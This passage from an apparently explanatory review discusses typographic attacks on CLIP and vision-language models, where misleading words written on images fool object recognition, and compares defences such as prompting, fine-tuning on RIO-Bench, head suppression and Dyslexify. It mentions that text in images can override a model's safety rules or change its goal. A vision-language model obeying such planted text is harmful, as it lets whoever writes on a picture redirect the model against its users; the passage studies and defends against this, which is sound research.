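Newer models weren't consistently better either. Waseda and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model from 2023, scored 73.7% on the attacked object questions, higher than any attacked score in the table. It reads text poorly, answering only about half of the plain reading questions correctly. Models that read better may be easier to mislead, but the scores come from two different teams, which may have used different prompts. The comparison also leaves out the leading commercial models of 2026, so it doesn't show how well they resist misleading text.

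### Prompts and training

Waseda and colleagues tried three defences. The first, taken from *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024), was a chain-of-thought prompt, which makes the model reason before it answers. That earlier study tested four open models and found that the stronger ones were harder to mislead but still vulnerable. The other two trained the model further on RIO-Bench's training pictures, one using only attacked object questions and the other using a balanced mixture of attacked object and reading questions. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

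| Defence | Objects, plain | Objects, attacked | Reading, plain | Reading, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 73.7% | 49.5% | 45.1% |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 86.1% | 71.4% | 46.1% | 42.1% |
| Training on object questions | 97.6% | 98.1% | 30.3% | 22.6% |
| Training on both kinds | 97.4% | 97.9% | 53.3% | 53.3% |

Training on object questions alone almost eliminated the effect of misleading words, but the model lost much of its ability to read. The loss was even larger for LLaVA-1.5-13B, whose score on plain reading questions fell from 54.5% to 15.3%. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on both kinds of question gave the same protection and slightly improved its reading. So a model can gain this protection without losing its ability to read, at least on this test.

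The chain-of-thought prompt didn't help LLaVA-1.5-7B answer questions about objects in attacked images, but it raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 68.3% to 78.7%. It also made both models worse at reading text, which Waseda and colleagues attribute to the prompt's focus on objects.

After either kind of training, LLaVA-1.5-7B did better on attacked pictures than on plain ones. It did best at the hard level (98.9% and 98.6%), which had misled it most before training. As with Defense-Prefix and PAINT, the written word in training is always wrong, so the model may have learned to avoid any option written in the picture. For the larger model, this pattern was weaker after training on object questions and absent after training on both kinds.

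The wording of the questions may also have helped. All the multiple-choice object questions begin "Which object is present in the image?", while the reading questions vary. A model could learn to ignore text whenever it sees this question, without learning to judge when text is relevant. Rephrasing the object questions would be an easy way to check this.

Waseda and colleagues also asked the models to name objects without giving them options. They scored the answers with

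$$R=M(\text{right object})-M(\text{misleading word})$$

where $M$ measures how well an answer matches a name, using CLIP's text encoder. After training on both kinds of question, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 60.5 on plain pictures and 52.9 on attacked ones. Some of this drop probably comes from the formula. If the right answer is "truck" and the misleading word is "car", a correct answer also matches the misleading word fairly well and loses points for it. At the easy level, where the two names are less alike, the score was 58.7.

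Waseda and colleagues say that existing defences gain robustness by sacrificing the model's ability to read text. Their experiments support this for the prompt and for training on object questions, but they didn't test Defense-Prefix, the projections or MirrorCLIP, which work only when CLIP is used as a classifier. The best evidence about CLIP itself is still the loss of reading ability that Hufe and colleagues measured with Dyslexify.

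*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an image encoder that takes a typed instruction about what to look for along with the picture. The researchers wrote the name of one ImageNet class on a picture of another, and could make the embedding represent either the object or the word by changing the instruction. Telling the encoder to ignore text also made it harder to mislead. This could give a vision-language model different information for different questions, though something would still have to choose the right instruction for each one.

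### Suppressing heads inside vision-language models

Head suppression is the only defence from the first table that researchers have adapted to current vision-language models. Many of these models have no class token, so in *Towards Robustness*, Liu and colleagues measured text attribution at the token for the top-left patch instead. Vision transformers reuse some patch tokens to store information about the whole picture, and Liu and colleagues expected the top-left token to be one of these.

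Setting the selected heads' output to zero (last column of the table of recent models) raised accuracy on attacked pictures by 0.9 to 1.7 points for the Qwen and Gemma models and hardly changed it for InternVL. The abstract calls these gains "substantial", which seems too strong. Gemma-3-12B regained only 1.5 of the 46 points it had lost to the misleading words. By comparison, Dyslexify recovered well over half of the loss on CLIP models.

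*Label-Free Localization* is more cautious about this result. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with dictionaries trained on each model's own image encoder, and also tried the gate that suppresses a head only when it is unusually active. With the gate, Gemma-3-12B answered 104 more of the 9,498 attacked questions correctly and Qwen3-VL-8B answered 143 more, gains too consistent to be chance. InternVL3.5-8B got as many right as before.

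It is less clear that the choice of heads mattered. For Gemma-3-12B, Liu and colleagues also suppressed the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

| Gemma-3-12B | No suppression | Selected heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 94.8% | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| Easy | 50.7% | 51.7% | 51.8% |
| Medium | 48.6% | 49.7% | 49.6% |
| Hard | 46.7% | 46.9% | 46.0% |

The random heads did just as well as the selected heads at the easy and medium levels. The selected heads did better only at the hard level and on plain pictures, and by less than a point. The comparison used only one random draw per level, but it gives little reason to think the method found the heads responsible for the problem in Gemma. On CLIP models, the selected heads had done better than all twenty random sets.

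The effect may be small because suppressing heads doesn't remove the letters from the patch tokens where they start out. For InternVL, the problem may instead be that its encoder has no small set of heads that handles text. When Liu and colleagues trained its dictionaries a second time, they got quite different heads in the deepest layers they examined.

Neither paper measured whether suppression makes these models worse at reading. In *Towards Robustness*, accuracy on plain pictures changed by between −0.3 and +0.6 points, but all the questions were about objects. Liu and colleagues expect some loss and leave measuring it to future work. RIO-Bench has reading questions about the same scenes, so they could run the same models on those questions with and without the selected heads.

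## Whether reading is an ability to keep or a shortcut to remove

If a defence makes CLIP worse at reading, how much that matters depends on whether CLIP should read at all. Researchers who think it shouldn't often call reading a "shortcut". The term has a fairly exact meaning in machine learning, and CLIP's reading fits it only in some cases.

### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on the training data and on new data of the same kind but fails on different data where the intended rule would still work.

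In their toy example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons. Every star in the training pictures is in the top right or bottom left, and every moon is in the top left or bottom right. The network could tell them apart by shape, location or number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and all three rules would work on new pictures made the same way. When the researchers moved the shapes, the network did no better than guessing, so it had learned to use location.

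Nothing in the training pictures favors shape over location. People consider shape the intended rule because they already know what stars and moons are, and Geirhos and colleagues admit that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". This makes the definition hard to apply to CLIP, because OpenAI trained it to match images with captions, not to name objects. Reading the title on a book cover is a correct way to match captions, and it also works on new books. Liu and colleagues similarly describe recognizing objects and reading text as two abilities that come from the same training objective.

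When a delivery van has a company's name painted on it and the caption mentions the company, reading the name may be the only way to identify the company. Reading the name also identifies the company when it's on a mug, so it isn't a shortcut. CLIP would be taking a shortcut if it learned to treat the name as a sign of a van and then classified the mug as a van.

A watermark is usually unrelated to what the picture shows. Lin and colleagues call it a distractor, because it can lower the score of the right caption. An ordinary watermark isn't a shortcut, because a shortcut has to help during training. But if a photo agency sold mostly pictures of horses, its watermark could become one. Geirhos and colleagues describe a real case like this. A network for detecting pneumonia had learned to recognize which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan. It combined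 the hospital's identity with how common pneumonia was there, and did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

The apple labelled "iPod" fits the definition if the task is to name the object. Written names on the web often match the picture, so relying on the name works until someone attaches a false one. Relying on the fruit's appearance works even then. If the task is to report what the note says, "iPod" is the right answer.

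So the shortcut seems to be using a written word to answer a question about an object, not reading in general. Making CLIP unable to read would prevent this, but so would stopping it from using the word for that question.

### The case for removing it

Because parrot captions seem to interfere with learning what pictures show, Lin and colleagues call for changing the design of CLIP-like models or the practice of choosing training data by CLIP score. Maini and colleagues built T-MARS for a similar reason. It drops image-caption pairs when only the text in the image matches the caption.

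This argument is about how best to use training, so it supports dropping book covers from the data. It gives little reason to remove reading from a finished model, because removing it wouldn't recover the training already used on the covers.

Hufe and colleagues are more concerned with manipulation. They point out that text in a picture can make an image generator produce harmful content, and can override a vision-language model's safety rules or change its goal. In safety-critical applications, they expect the benefits of their "dyslexic" models to outweigh the loss of reading ability.

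This is convincing for a program that classifies skin lesions, since nothing written on the photograph should decide the diagnosis. It is less convincing for content moderation, which they also list among CLIP's safety-relevant uses, because a moderator needs to detect both hateful words and violent pictures. A model that can't read will miss a meme that is hateful because of its words, but a model that can read may let a violent picture through because someone wrote "kittens" on it.

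### The case for keeping it

Text may be the only difference between two images, such as pictures of two white pill bottles with different labels, or two photographs of a crowd with different slogans on the placards. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that slogans and brand logos carry part of the meaning of web images. Documents are the extreme case, because a picture of a contract without its text shows only a sheet of paper.

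The separate text-recognition program that Cao and colleagues suggest would cover some of these uses. But you can't tell from a transcription alone whether "Exit" is a sign above a door or the title on a film poster. That requires combining the words with the rest of the picture, which people expect a vision-language model to do.

### What BLIP gains and loses

The best evidence of a trade-off comes from the BLIP models that Lin and colleagues trained on different sets of 3 million image-text pairs from LAION-2B. In the table, COCO and VQAv2 mostly test whether a model understands what a picture shows, while TextCaps and TextVQA require reading. The caption scores are CIDEr scores, which can exceed 100. CIDEr compares the phrases in a caption with those in several human captions and gives rare phrases more weight.

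| Training images | COCO captions | TextCaps captions | VQAv2 questions | TextVQA questions | TextCaps, finding the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without text | 116.2 | 41.5 | 71.2% | 13.7% | 31.8% |
| Random | 115.6 | 53.7 | 71.1% | 15.4% | 56.3% |
| Only with text | 108.9 | 92.1 | 68.9% | 19.1% | 70.1% |
| CLIP score falls by at least 0.2 without the text | 98.7 | 94.4 | 66.0% | 21.1% | 64.2% |
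| CLIP score falls by at least 0.3 without the text | 95.3 | 91.1 | 64.2% | 18.4% | 60.1% |

Images with text helped with reading and hurt the other tasks, so Lin and colleagues recommend a careful mixture of data. In this experiment, though, removing all images with text made the model much worse at reading and barely improved its other results. More than half of LAION-2B's images contain text, yet the model trained on random pairs did almost as well on COCO and VQAv2 as the one trained on images without text, and it was much better at finding the right TextCaps image.

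At the other extreme, the model trained on pairs whose scores depended most on text did worse on everything in the table than the model trained on ordinary images with text. This may be because reading tasks also require recognizing objects. For example, a good TextCaps caption has to mention that the words are on a bottle, and a model trained mostly on posters and book covers may not recognize the bottle.

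These results probably understate how much text in training images harms CLIP. In Lin and colleagues' CLIP experiments, leaving out images with text improved object recognition more clearly. The BLIP models had extra training on COCO before the test, which could have made up for some of what they hadn't learned earlier. They also all read poorly, scoring at most 21.1% on TextVQA, so the results may not apply to models trained on billions of image-text pairs.

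### A model that reads its captions

*CLIPPO* (Tschannen, Mustafa and Houlsby, 2022) replaces CLIP's two encoders with a single vision transformer and keeps the same loss. Software draws each caption on a blank image, and the network processes the photograph and the drawn caption in separate passes. CLIPPO therefore has to read to understand any caption, so it should be especially vulnerable if reading text in pictures inevitably makes a model easy to mislead.

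Its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 61.4%, compared with 65.1% for an ordinary CLIP model trained on the same data. Most of this loss comes from sharing one network between images and captions. A model that shared the network but received captions as text scored 62.3%, so reading them as pixels lowered accuracy by only about one point. With a larger network, the drop was 0.4 points.

On Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs of labelled objects, the smaller CLIPPO model chose the object over the word 89.4% of the time and the comparable CLIP model 85.0% of the time, a difference of about seven photographs. Writing wrong class names across the middle of ImageNet pictures lowered accuracy by 7.3 points for CLIPPO and 7.0 for CLIP. The researchers conclude that CLIPPO is no more vulnerable than the other models.

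Words at the top of the picture, where CLIPPO's captions appeared during training, lowered CLIPPO's accuracy by only 1.2 points, compared with 2.0 for CLIP. The researchers suggest that CLIPPO may distinguish captions from text that belongs to a scene. However, the original accuracies of CLIPPO and the shared network with typed captions seem to be swapped in the table. If the drops in accuracy are swapped too, CLIPPO lost 2.3 points, more than CLIP did.

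CLIPPO is good evidence that a model can depend on reading without being unusually easy to mislead. It doesn't show that reading is harmless, because the ordinary CLIP model it was compared with could probably read too. Both models were also misled by the labels much less than OpenAI's models usually are. Google trained both on WebLI, a collection of 10 billion web images. It also used WebLI to train the SigLIP models, so the dataset may partly explain why they did well on *SCAM*.

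Training CLIPPO to understand longer text did reduce its accuracy on images. When pairs of consecutive sentences from a text collection made up a quarter of each batch, its average on a set of English-language tasks rose from 68.6 to 74.4, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 61.4% to 57.4%. The larger model's ImageNet accuracy fell by only 1.4 points with the same change. Tschannen and colleagues explain that the sentences replace image–caption pairs in the batch, which makes the image task easier and the training less effective. The loss may therefore come from having fewer pictures per batch rather than from a conflict between reading and seeing.

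### Writing class names on pictures to help

Shi and Yang (2023), in *LoGoPrompt*, turned the typographic attack into a method for improving classification. They kept CLIP's encoders fixed and trained only the prompt, using up to 16 labelled photographs per class. Their software replaces a small block of each photograph with a picture of a class name. If $x$ is the photograph, $y$ its right class and $x_c$ the photograph with the name of class $c$ pasted in, the loss is

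$$L=-\log\frac{\min\big(p_y(x),\,p_y(x_y)\big)}{\sum_{k}\max\big(p_{c_k}(x),\,p_{c_k}(x_{c_k})\big)}$$

The sum covers the five wrong classes to which CLIP gives the highest probabilities. The loss is low when the right class has a high probability with or without its name in the picture, and each wrong class has a low probability even when its name is there. Suppose there is one wrong class, the right class's probability never falls below 0.5, and pasting in the wrong class's name raises that class's probability from 0.3 to 0.6. The loss is then 0.18. If training reduces the 0.6 to 0.35, the loss falls to −0.36.

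To classify a new photograph, the method pastes each of the five most likely class names into a separate copy. It gives each of these classes the higher of its probabilities in the original photograph and in the copy with its name, then chooses the class with the highest value.

With 16 photographs per class, this gave 66.3% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 63.0% for an earlier method that also learns a prompt but doesn't paste in names. The average gain over eleven datasets was 2.9 points. Most of the gain on ImageNet required the loss that also penalizes wrong names. Adding pictures of the class names to the training data gave only 63.1%, and pasting the right names into the photographs with an ordinary loss gave 63.5%.

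LoGoPrompt is therefore weak evidence that written names help by themselves. Its method seems to train CLIP to compare a name with the picture, which is close to what a defence must do. Repeating the experiment with meaningless strings instead of names would show how much of the gain depends on reading.

### Encoders trained to read

Developers of some newer encoders have tried to improve their models' reading. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) trained SigLIP 2, a family of encoders from Google DeepMind, with a small text generator attached to the image encoder. They trained the generator to write captions for whole images and for marked regions, then discarded it after training. They cite earlier evidence that this method improves text recognition. The generator receives the patch tokens before the encoder combines them into one embedding, so the training rewards keeping useful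 details, such as letters, in the patches.

One version, NaFlex, is partly meant for documents. The standard encoder squeezes every picture into a square, which distorts the letters on a tall receipt. NaFlex nearly preserves the picture's proportions, rounding each side to a whole number of patches. With 16-pixel patches, this changes a 400-pixel side by at most 15 pixels, or just under 4%. NaFlex can also use up to 1,024 patches instead of the usual 256.

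SigLIP 2 also recognized objects better than its predecessor. For the ViT-B/16 model with 256-pixel images, ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.7% to 79.1%. Because the team changed several things at once, this doesn't show that training for reading helps with recognizing objects, but any harm from that training was too small to cancel the other improvements.

In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a large encoder only to match images and videos with captions, then looked for useful information in its intermediate layers. They found features suited to reading text, answering questions, detecting objects and estimating depth. The best layer differed from task to task and often came before the final output.

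They trained separate versions of the encoder to make these features available at the output. One works with a language model, and the other handles tasks that depend on location, such as detection. The first, paired with an 8-billion-parameter language model, scored 94.6 out of 100 on DocVQA, a set of questions about documents. An engineer can choose the encoder that suits the task, but each one still processes a picture the same way whatever the question is.

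They also trained on mirrored pictures and report that this did not harm text recognition. MirrorCLIP works only if mirrored words are hard to read, so it might not protect an encoder that has learned to match mirrored words with ordinary captions, because that encoder might read words in both directions.

### Reading only when the task requires it

If the shortcut is using a word to answer the wrong question, the obvious solution is to read for some questions and ignore text for others. CLIP makes this difficult because it computes the image embedding before anyone asks a question. For an image embedding $u$ and a question $q$, the answer is

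$$\arg\max_k\; s\big(u,\,v_k(q)\big)$$

where $v_k(q)$ is the embedding of the $k$-th possible caption. Only the captions can depend on the question. If "What is this?" and "What does the note say?" both use the captions "Granny Smith" and "iPod", they must get the same answer.

A fixed vector can still be used to answer both questions if it represents objects and words in separate directions and the captions specify whether to compare objects or words. Suppose an embedding has four numbers, for the fruit, the device, the letters "iPod" and the letters "Granny Smith", and the labelled apple's embedding is (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0).

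| Question | Caption | Caption embedding | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the object? | the fruit | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.6 |
| What is the object? | the device | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| What does the note say? | the word "iPod" | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.8 |
| What does the note say? | the words "Granny Smith" | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 |

Both answers are now right, although the image embedding hasn't changed. Materzyńska and colleagues' two projections suggest that real embeddings allow something like this, with some loss of accuracy. A search engine could store one embedding for each picture and apply the "forget to spell" or "learn to spell" projection depending on the query. Someone would still have to decide which projection a query needs, because a person who types "apple" might want the fruit, the company's logo or a sign at a market.

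This works for a label of one or two words but not for a page of text, because CLIP's embedding seems to record roughly which words are present and little about their order. Vision-language models avoid this problem because the language model receives the patch tokens along with the question, so it can use either the object or the letters, as the question requires. On RIO-Bench, training on both kinds of question made LLaVA resist misleading words without losing its ability to read.

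Another option is to give the question to the image encoder. CLIPPO does this by drawing the question at the top of the picture. After fine-tuning, it scored 66.3 on VQAv2, compared with 63.3 for the ordinary CLIP encoder given the same kind of picture. But the encoder's output then depends on the question, so a search engine would have to process every picture again for each new query. Drawing the question in the picture could also create a new weakness, because someone could write a different question on an object in the scene.

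Liu and colleagues' gate doesn't provide this kind of control, because it responds to the picture and not to the question.

Even perfect control over when a model reads would not protect it from false text that it needs to read. A delivery robot has to read house numbers to do its job, and someone can put up a false one. The robot therefore has to check what it reads against other evidence, such as a map or the numbers on neighboring houses.
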